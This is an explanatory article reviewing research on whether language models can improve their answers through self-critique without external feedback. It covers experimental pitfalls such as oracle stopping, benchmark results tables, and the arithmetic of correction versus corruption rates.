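# Can language models improve their outputs by judging themselves without external feedback?

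## What counts as judging oneself without external feedback?

In intrinsic self-correction, a language model revises its own answer using only the task, its output and its own judgement, without an answer key, search engine, running program, human reader or second model to consult. Researchers took up the idea because outside checks cost money and do not exist for many of the tasks people give language models. It also bears on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, since a model that could reliably judge its own conduct would need less human supervision. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether it works. Much of the disagreement stems from experiments that were called self-correction but used outside information.

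A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A separate routine picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the routine always picks the most likely token. At 0.7, a common setting, the same question can produce a different answer on each run, some right and some wrong.

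A chat turn is one message in a conversation, from the user or from the model. Before each new reply, the software feeds the whole conversation back in as input. So when a user asks a model to look at its answer again, the model receives that answer as text to read, next to the original question. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, write the second attempt as

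$$\hat{y}^{(2)} \sim p_\theta(y \mid x, \hat{y}^{(1)}),$$

which means a fresh sample from the same model, given the task $x$ and the first answer $\hat{y}^{(1)}$.

### The loop

In a self-critique loop, one model repeatedly critiques and revises its own answer. The standard version, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), uses three prompts. The first asks for an answer, the second shows the model the task and the answer and asks for feedback, and the third adds the feedback and asks for a better version. The model alternates between feedback and revision until the feedback contains a signal to stop, with a limit of four rounds in the paper's experiments. Every earlier draft and critique stays in the prompt, and the model's parameters don't change.

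Many later experiments borrowed their prompt wording from *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023). In one example from the paper, a model had to find the total monthly income of Valerie, her brother and their mother. Valerie earns $5,000, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice as much as the two combined. The model worked out each income correctly but answered $30,000, the mother's income alone. The next prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," and the model replied that the total should include all three people. After a final prompt, "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer," it gave the correct total of $45,000.

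The same two prompts can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5.00, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. The model first answered $75, which is correct. When asked to find problems with its answer, it described one that did not exist and changed the answer to $37.50. Any account of revision therefore needs both the correction rate, the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the corruption rate, the share of initially right answers that become wrong.

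### Revising, choosing and training

The computing time used to revise one answer can instead be used to generate several and select one. Self-consistency samples several answers independently and takes the most common one, so the model does not judge them. In best-of-N, the model reads its own N answers and picks the one it rates highest. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, distinguish both from self-correction because neither rewrites an answer. Closed-loop self-training, in which a model learns from labels or rewards that only it produced, differs from all of these because it changes the model itself.

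Counting a model's answers can give quite different results from having the model judge them. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) drew eight answers to each of 150 competition mathematics problems from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The most common answer was right on 58.0% of the problems, and the answer the model picked as best was right on 46.7%.

Such a judgement can be good or bad in two separate respects, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of a model that reports 75% confidence over a set of questions, which should get 75% of them right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the average score. Psychologists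 usually call it metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same paper reports 0.778 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice test, although the model was also overconfident on that test.

A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not discriminate between right and wrong answers. A model that reports 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one discriminates perfectly, despite being badly calibrated. Discrimination matters more for a self-critique loop, which has to select the answers to revisit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that rescaling the scores afterwards can often repair calibration. Rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong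 ones that have the same score. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) warns that a difference in discrimination between models may only reflect a difference in skill at the task.

### How outside information gets in

External feedback is information about an answer's quality that comes from outside the model. An answer key is the clearest example. Error messages from running the model's code also count, because they contain information the model did not have. Retrieved web pages and critiques by a different model count for the same reason.

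Other forms of external feedback are easier to miss. In Reflexion, a model writes notes on a failed attempt before trying again. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reproduces a Reflexion prompt stating that the model has tried the question before "and failed", which somebody could write only after checking the answer. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and let them retry the ones they had missed. Every model's score rose even when the models were told only that they had been wrong. Renze and Guven leave open whether the models took more care or moved on to their second choice.

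A critique prompt can also supply information missing from the first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given words, and Madaan and colleagues report that revision raised ChatGPT's score on it from 44.0 to 67.0. But Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all of the words, while the critique prompt told it to identify missing ones. When they moved the requirement into the first prompt, the first drafts beat the published revised ones, and a round of self-correction made those first drafts worse. They also rule out trying many critique prompts on a benchmark and keeping the one that scores best, since that search uses human feedback or questions with known answers. The worked examples of good feedback in Self-Refine's prompts are a borderline case, and Madaan and colleagues acknowledge them as a form of supervision.

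Even without any external feedback, a second look can help in principle, because it gives the model more computation and some answers are far easier to check than to find. Tao and colleagues argue that it cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer, because the model produced its first answer from the task and its own parameters, and rereading that answer adds nothing to either. This is correct as a statement about information, but it doesn't rule out gains from more computation. Working out a long multiplication on paper adds no information about the product either, yet people get it right more often that way. Kamoi and colleagues give an example of an answer that is easy to check, the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Finding a solution takes search, but anyone can check one by doing the arithmetic. Whether checking is easier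 than answering in most other tasks is an empirical question.

### Oracle stopping

The most consequential leak is oracle stopping, which uses the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. The model never sees the answer, but the experimenter's program compares each attempt with the answer key and sends back only the wrong ones for revision. Because the model never revises a right answer, accuracy cannot fall, and any lucky change to a right answer counts as a gain.

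Figures from *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) show how much harm revising only the failed outputs can hide. A locally run model wrote solutions to 164 programming problems and then revised them. The revision fixed 4 programs and broke 51, lowering accuracy from 95.1% to 66.5%. If the model had revised only the eight programs that failed, it could not have broken any working ones, and the same 4 repairs would have raised accuracy to 97.6%.

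Huang and colleagues went further and took the model out of the correction step altogether. CommonSenseQA is a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each, and GPT-3.5 got 75.8% of them right on the first try. With two rounds of self-correction and oracle stopping it reached 89.7%, which looks impressive. Their comparison replaced the revision with blind guessing among the options not yet tried:

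- In round one, a guess has a one-in-four chance, so the 24.2% of wrong answers shrink to about 18.2%.
- In round two, three options remain, and about 12.1% are still wrong. Accuracy is 87.9%.
- After round four no wrong options are left, and accuracy is 100%.

(The formula printed in the paper is off by one round, but the published figures follow this arithmetic.) For GPT-4, a stronger model, guessing reached 91.0% after two rounds, compared with 85.5% for self-correction. A guesser cannot find errors, so almost all of GPT-3.5's improvement could have come from the answer key.

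The usual significance tests don't correct for the bias of retrying only the questions a model missed. Renze and Guven had their models do this, then compared the number of answers that changed from wrong to right with the number that changed from right to wrong. The second number had to be zero because no correct answers were retried. Eleven corrected answers out of 1,000 are therefore enough for p < 0.001, regardless of what caused the corrections.

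### How the definition became stricter

Huang and colleagues introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where a model revises its answer without external feedback, and reported that accuracy on reasoning tasks did not improve in these cases. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and grouped studies by what was available during revision but not when the first answer was written. They ask whether a study began from the "best-possible initial responses", meaning first answers made with all the information available at the correction stage.

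| Category | What is new at the revision stage | Example | What a gain can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Nothing | The model rereads its solution to a maths problem | The model can correct itself unaided |
| Fair-asymmetric | Information that could not easily have improved the first answer | Running code after the model has written it | Outside information helps a model correct its best answer |
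| Unfair-asymmetric | Information or instructions that the first answer could have used | Web search at the revision stage only | At most, that the final output beats other methods |
| Cross-model | Another model's feedback or revision | A small trained critic for a large model | At most, that the final output beats other methods |
| Oracle | The correct answer | Stopping when the answer matches the key | Nothing about practical use |

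Several of the best-known positive results relied on external feedback or weak first prompts. In their reasoning tests, Kim and colleagues used oracle stopping, in which the correct answers determine when the model stops revising. They disclosed this and reported that accuracy dropped without it. A Reflexion experiment on question answering based its feedback on whether the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones. Two other studies started from weak first prompts. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, the model revised harmful replies that no instruction had told it to avoid. In Self-Refine, some first prompts contained examples that did not fit the task, or even wrong labels, while the correction prompts were sound. Improvement from a weak first prompt is still real, and a user who only wants a better text may not care where it came from. But a better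 first prompt might have produced the same improvement without a critique.

After discounting such cases, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone let a model correct its own answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name with a separate question. Kamoi similarly told Communications of the ACM, in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, that the reported successes often involved answers with obvious faults. The survey only briefly covers models such as OpenAI's o1, which learned to recognise their own mistakes through reinforcement learning, so its conclusion applies to older models. The terminology is still used loosely. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) has "Self-Improving LLMs" in its subtitle, but its method retries only the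 failures that an external verifier has flagged.

### A fair test

A fair test of intrinsic self-correction gives the reviser the same information as the writer. Every answer goes through revision, whether right or wrong, and revision stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the model decides to stop. The first prompt states every requirement that appears in the critique prompt, and the experimenter puts equal effort into both prompts. Kamoi and colleagues say that researchers who report that self-correction fails should also have used a strong critique prompt.

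To show that self-judgement is worth using, a study also has to compare it with a method that uses the same amount of computation. An initial answer followed by three rounds of critique and revision takes seven calls to the model. Mirzaei argues that this should be compared with a majority vote over seven independent attempts, or more exactly over as many attempts as use the same number of tokens. In his tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, a single answer used 543 tokens on average and was right 66.7% of the time. Drawing eight answers and having the model pick the best raised accuracy to 71.3% and used 4,335 tokens. Self-consistency, which takes the majority vote instead, reached 73.7% with the same number of tokens. The difference between the two methods is within the noise for 150 questions, but because the vote did at least as well, none of the 4.6-point gain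 over a single answer can be credited to the model's judgement.

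## Does accuracy rise when a model checks and revises its answer?

Whether revision raises accuracy depends mostly on the task. In experiments published between 2023 and mid-2026, revision helped most when a model could test its answer against explicit conditions. On school maths and general-knowledge questions, revision often left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Some of the reported gains are hard to interpret because the model was encouraged to work more carefully when revising than when first answering.

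### Early gains on open-ended tasks

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Scores rose by about 20 points on average, but very unevenly. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What the score measures | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Judges' preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Judges' preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
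| Inventing acronyms | Judges' preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Using all the given words | Share of words used | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Speeding up code | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school maths | Share of problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

For dialogue replies, judges compared the first draft with the revision, and the two preference scores add up to 100. A score of 74.6 therefore means that judges preferred the revision in about three comparisons out of four, not that accuracy rose by 49 points. Some judges were people and others were GPT-4. Madaan and colleagues report that GPT-4's preferences agreed with people's 68% to 82% of the time, depending on the task.

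Part of the improvement came from the feedback itself. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. Most of the improvement came early. On the task of using all the given words, the average over the three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 in the first round, then to 46.7 in the second and 49.7 in the third.

Madaan and colleagues also tested whether writing more drafts would work as well as refining one. They had ChatGPT produce four answers without feedback, and human judges preferred the refined answer to all four. This comparison is useful for open-ended writing, where a majority vote can't choose an answer because no two drafts are the same.

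Checking and revising barely changed accuracy on maths problems. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1% and ChatGPT rose from 74.8% to 75.0%. The change was small because, in 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, accuracy rose by more than 5 points.

### Losses on reasoning tasks

Huang and colleagues chose three benchmarks on which earlier studies had reported large gains with oracle stopping: CommonSenseQA, GSM8K (1,319 grade-school maths problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). They first reproduced the gains using the answer key, then removed the key and let the models decide whether to keep their answers. GPT-3.5 answered every question, while the other models answered samples of 200 (100 for HotpotQA).

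| Model | Benchmark | First answer (%) | With oracle stopping | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
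| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Without the answer key, no model improved on any benchmark. GPT-3.5 had the largest drop, on CommonSenseQA, where its accuracy fell by half after one round of revision. The wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, so a model told to find problems with its answer can easily switch to another.

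The wording of the critique prompt changed the size of the loss. Llama 2 solved 62.0% of the maths problems before revision and 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0% after one round, depending on which of three prompts it received. The prompt that caused the smallest loss in maths ("Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation") caused the largest on CommonSenseQA, where Llama 2's accuracy fell to 24.0%. With the same prompt, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a percentage point on GSM8K, or one question out of 200. Several of the losses for the two GPT-4 models are small enough to be noise, so the absence of any gain across four models and several prompts is a firmer result than the losses themselves.

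Huang and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation. If a good prompt has already produced the model's best answer, a further instruction to look for faults adds no information about the problem and can only lead the model to a different answer. This explanation depends on the first answer being the best the model can produce, which need not be true. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning, and suggest that models may be better at judging whether a reply is inappropriate than whether an argument is correct.

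### Voting with the same number of answers

Huang and colleagues also compared multi-agent debate with self-consistency on all of GSM8K, using equal compute for each. In the debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's answers and revised their own, so the comparison did not test a single model reviewing its own work.

| Answers generated | Debate (%) | Self-consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no debate or vote) | 76.7 | 76.7 |
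| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate beat a single answer by more than 6 points, but a majority vote over the same number of answers did better. A second round of debate added nothing, while the vote kept improving. Debate therefore seems to be an inefficient way of finding the majority answer, rather than a way for models to correct each other's mistakes.

For a single model, the gap between self-correction and voting is larger, though the comparison is less exact because the voting result comes from a slightly older version of the model. GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% on GSM8K after two rounds of self-correction, which took five calls, and 82.5% with a vote among three independent answers.

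### A broader benchmark

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reported more favourable results. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, tests 11 correction methods on a range of models, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Four of the methods are intrinsic: Self-Refine, the prompts from Kim and colleagues, Reflexion without its usual tools, and Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its first answer. The table gives average accuracy across models on four of the datasets. MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

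| Method | CommonSenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 80.0 | 86.5 | 75.1 | 18.6 |
| Step-by-step prompt, no revision | 78.0 | 92.0 | 72.6 | 16.5 |
| Kim and colleagues' prompts | 76.3 | 87.0 | 74.9 | 20.0 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 78.5 | 92.2 | 79.3 | 37.4 |
| Self-Refine | 81.1 | 91.7 | 81.8 | 40.7 |
| Reflexion without tools | 63.9 | 67.6 | 65.0 | 19.3 |

The largest gains, on GPQA, are the least trustworthy because the first answers averaged 18.6%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. Something other than difficulty must have lowered the scores, perhaps the prompt or the way the program extracted the answers. A 22-point rise from such a baseline is poor evidence that models found and fixed their mistakes. The gains of 4 to 7 points on MATH are more believable, as are the results of a separate test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet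 used Chain-of-Verification on three of the harder datasets, with a correction rate of 40.8% and a corruption rate of 7.5%.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also says that a simple chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering, is competitive with the correction methods. This is true on GSM8K, where the prompt scored 92.0% without any revision, matching the best intrinsic method, but not in general. On five of the seven datasets the step-by-step prompt scored below the plain one, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 12.6 points lower. Its main advantage was speed. On a sample of 150 MATH problems, it used 1,804 tokens per problem and got 69.5% right, while Chain-of-Verification used 2,019 and got 75.0%. The benchmark has no self-consistency baseline, so its results don't establish whether a majority vote over several sampled answers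 would have done better still.

### Answers that a model can check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) expected revision to work on some tasks and not others, and chose six benchmarks to find out which. One is a set of satisfiability problems, whose answers are easy to check. BIG-Bench Extra Hard contains 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle, some open-ended and some multiple-choice. They also used the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The other three benchmarks are word games. All models ran at temperature 0 and revised every answer once.

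The table shows scores before and after revision. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement. Scores are percentages except for Wordle, where 1 is a perfect score, and Codenames, which is scored in points.

| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
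| Extra Hard, open | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| Extra Hard, choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Last Exam, choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37* | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28* | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7* | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
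| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29* | 1.89 → 2.07* |

The Gemini Pro column combines results from two models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the experiments, so the results for the exam questions, Wordle and Hangman come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Satisfiability problems show why it helps to have answers that can be checked. The solver must assign true or false to each variable so that every condition, called a clause, is met. A clause might require that x17 be true or x18 be false. One of the problems has 40 clauses and 19 variables, which allow 524,288 possible assignments, but checking a proposed assignment takes only 40 simple look-ups. A failed look-up identifies a clause the assignment doesn't satisfy. If all 40 succeed, the answer is right and the model has good reason to keep it.

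A model answering a multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, has no comparable test. It can solve the problem again or judge whether its answer looks right, but any misconception that produced the answer can also distort that judgment.

The changes in individual answers fit this explanation. On satisfiability, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected wrong answers on 17.9% of the problems and made no right answers wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, it got 11.0% of the questions right at first. Revision made most of those answers wrong (8.5% of all questions) but corrected wrong answers on another 11.0%, so accuracy rose slightly. At accuracies this low, many of the changes probably replaced one guess with another.

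### How much the prompts contributed

Stav and colleagues kept new facts about the task out of their revision prompts, but these prompts contained better instructions than the first prompts. For satisfiability, the first prompt asked the model to analyse the formula and give an assignment. The second told it to act as a strict, sceptical verifier and go through the clauses one by one. Including the same advice in the first prompt might have produced part of the gain without a second call.

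Gains on BIG-Bench Extra Hard are harder to attribute to revision. The first prompt told the model to be a precise engine for short or multiple-choice answers, and only the final revision prompt mentioned thinking step by step, so some of the improvement may come from the model reasoning at length for the first time. The exam questions are a better test of revision because both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. All five models scored higher on these questions after revision, but only two of the improvements were significant.

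The same difference in prompts complicates the study's most general finding, that revision tended to help more on puzzle types whose answers were rated easier to verify and on those rated as needing more reasoning. Stav and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate each of the 23 puzzle types from 1 to 100 for verifiability and need for reasoning. The Spearman's rank correlation between the ratings and the average gain from revision was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

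Individual puzzle types show the pattern and its exceptions:

- Zebra puzzles, which ask who owns what from a list of clues, gained 16.2 points. They scored 97 for reasoning but only 36 for verifiability.
- Counting objects gained 10.1 points, with 34 for reasoning and 70 for verifiability.
- Recommending a film lost 4.3 points, with low ratings on both.
- Finding the first mistake in a worked solution to a bracket-matching problem had the highest verifiability rating, 83, but gained only 3.1 points.

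The correlation with reasoning would make sense if the second prompt helped mainly by allowing more thought. The correlation with verifiability is harder to explain that way, and the two ratings were only weakly correlated with each other (0.19). However, the correlation with verifiability was significant for only three of the five models when each was analyzed separately. The ratings also came from two language models, which agreed closely but could share misconceptions about what is easy to check.

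Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with other ways of using the extra model calls. For satisfiability, a majority vote would be a poor baseline because two correct assignments can differ. A better one would be to generate several assignments and have the model check each. For the multiple-choice questions, self-consistency is the obvious missing baseline.

### Games without a single right answer

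In Wordle and Hangman, the revision prompt presented the model's guess as another player's suggestion, which the model could accept or replace. These results therefore show how a model judges a guess that it has no reason to think is its own.

The one clear case of excessive revision was in Codenames. The model sees three target words and three decoys, and gives a one-word clue meant to lead a partner to the targets. The partner gains a point for each target chosen and loses one for each decoy. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues conclude that it replaced clues almost automatically instead of keeping the good ones, and suggest treating a very high revision rate as a warning sign.

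A high revision rate is an imperfect warning sign. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and improved significantly. The revision rate therefore has to be read together with the score, which shows whether the new clues are better than the old ones.

### Restating the problem before revising

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critique with a restatement of the problem. In its method, Self-Thought, the model first answers as usual. It is then told to restate the problem, without solving it yet, in a fixed template that covers the key quantities, the rules a solution must obey, a more general version of the task, a version in programming terms and the expected form of the answer. Finally, the model writes a detailed solution based on the restatement.

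They tested four models on the Game of 24, alphabetical sorting, finding a checkmate in one move, and two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. The averages over the five tasks, after one round, were:

| Model | First answer (%) | Self-Refine | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 25 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 78 |
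| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 72 |

Most of the gain for GPT-4o mini came from two tasks with easily checked answers. Its accuracy rose from 38.8% to 87.8% on the Game of 24 and from 55% to 100% on sorting. The competition results are less certain because each year has only 30 problems, so a rise from 20% to 30% on AIME 2024 means three more correct answers.

In one trace of the method, GPT-4o mini received the numbers 4, 8, 11 and 13 and answered (13 − 11) × 8 + 4, which is 20. It repeated this expression after the first restatement, and after the second it answered (13 − 11) × (8 + 4), which is 24. The two restatements are nearly identical, so chance may have contributed as much to the success as the template did.

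Something about the full template, not just the extra calls, contributed to the overall result. When Wan and colleagues replaced the template with a plain summary of the task, GPT-4o mini scored 26.5% on the Game of 24, lower than its first answers. It scored even lower when they used a list of the task's inputs and constraints, followed by an instruction to reason step by step. These tests don't isolate which feature of the template mattered.

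Self-Thought is less clearly a form of self-correction. Its prompts contain no question about whether the model's first answer was right. The algorithm lists that answer among the inputs to the final step, but the printed prompt has slots only for the question and the restatement. If the models received the prompt as printed, the final step is a better-prepared second attempt rather than a revision of the first. Distil-Thought, a variant for smaller models, is not intrinsic self-correction because it gives them a template from GPT-4o mini, chosen from cases in which GPT-4o mini had successfully corrected its answer.

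Wan and colleagues report that their methods matched or beat self-consistency on o3-mini and a small Qwen model. They compared three or five rounds of revision with a vote over three or five sampled answers. But each round takes two calls, one to restate the problem and one to solve it. Five rounds therefore use 11 calls, including the first answer, so a vote over 11 answers would have been a fairer comparison.

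### Less to gain with stronger models

Revision tends to improve accuracy less when the first answers are already good. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, Gemini Pro gained about one point on each set of exam and puzzle questions, while weaker models often gained five or more. None of the experiments described here includes a model released in the second half of 2026.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* draws the same conclusion about reasoning models, which learn in training to work through a problem at length before answering. It attributes their small gains to the checking they already do. The evidence for this is limited. It comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3, which the benchmark counts as a reasoning model because its training drew on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 started at 95.1% on GSM8K and 91.7% on HumanEval, so it had little room to improve. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model,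 gained considerably on most datasets. But its first answers scored only 19.9% on HumanEval, where every other model exceeded 60%, so its gains may reflect a faulty baseline.

Plain Self-Refine lowered the accuracy of the two reasoning models that Wan and colleagues tested. The largest drop was DeepSeek-R1's on the Game of 24, from 84.7% to 52.0%. Answers in this game are easy to check, but evidently that does not protect a right answer unless the model carries out the check and relies on the result. Part of the drop may be an artefact. In the same experiment, a revision method based on a checklist lowered o3-mini's accuracy on this game from 86.7% to zero, which looks more like a failure to give the answer in the required format than a failure at arithmetic.

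## When does a second pass repair more answers than it spoils?

A second pass raises accuracy when it repairs more answers than it spoils. That depends on the correction rate (the share of wrong answers it fixes), the corruption rate (the share of right answers it spoils) and how many answers were right to begin with. A more accurate first pass leaves fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil.

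### The break-even condition

Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $c$ the correction rate and $k$ the corruption rate. A share $1-k$ of the right answers stays right and a share $c$ of the wrong ones becomes right, so the new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-k) + (1-a)c.$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

$$a' - a = (1-a)c - ak.$$

The first term is the share of all answers that revision repairs, and the second is the share it spoils. Accuracy therefore rises only if

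$$\frac{c}{k} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The right-hand side is the ratio of right to wrong answers before revision. Reitich (2026) emphasises in *Correction and Corruption* that the formula is exact accounting, not a theory of how models revise. It holds for any set of answers scored by the same rule before and after revision, including exam answers that students change.

The required ratio rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. The last column below shows the largest share of its correct answers a model can spoil without lowering its accuracy, if it repairs 30% of its wrong ones.

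| Accuracy before revision | Ratio of correction to corruption needed | Highest affordable corruption rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30% |
| 75% | 3 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% |

A model with 95% accuracy would become less accurate if it spoiled more than one in 19 of its right answers, even if it repaired every wrong one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that the errors strong models still make are harder to fix, so these models may also have lower correction rates.

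### Four worked cases

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted repaired and spoiled answers for 29 models with downloadable weights. Two of those results appear below, next to two from Stav and colleagues. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

| | Mistral Large, satisfiability | Claude Haiku 4.5, Extra Hard (choice) | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ |
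|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 81 of 234 | 140 of 400 | 230 of 1,319 | 2,921 of 3,270 |
| Repaired | 76 | 51 | 381 | 122 |
| Spoiled | 5 | 53 | 44 | 159 |
| Correction rate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Corruption rate | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Ratio of the two | 8.0 | 0.52 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Ratio needed | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 8.4 |
| Change in accuracy | +30.3 points | −0.5 | +25.5 | −1.1 |

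Mistral Large exceeded its threshold by a factor of 15. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell just short of its own. Its accuracy dropped by half a point, which is well within the noise, because the 51 answers that revision corrected nearly offset the 53 it spoiled.

The results for the two Llama models show how much starting accuracy matters. Both models repaired the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one spoiled its right answers much less often. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with more than eight right answers for every wrong one.

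The smaller model's large gain should be treated with some caution. It got only 17.4% of these grade-school problems right at first, yet *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on much harder competition problems. Zhang's first prompt or the way answers were extracted probably lowered the initial score. If so, some of the "repairs" were answers the model could have given the first time.

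Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a set of questions about inferring causes from correlations. Zhang also tested five revision prompts on 11 models, using the same first answers to BoolQ questions for each prompt. Average accuracy fell with every prompt, but it fell least with the neutral one. More forceful instructions to switch answers increased the number of spoiled answers more than the number of repaired ones.

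### Lowering the corruption rate

If strong models lose accuracy mainly by changing right answers to wrong ones, a prompt that makes them more reluctant to change an answer should help. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng tested repeated revision with seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

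Liu and Meng then gave GPT-4o mini a prompt that told it to verify its answer first. Its corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate cannot cause a 6.2-point loss in one round, so the loss must have built up over several. The prompt made almost no difference to models that already spoiled very few answers.

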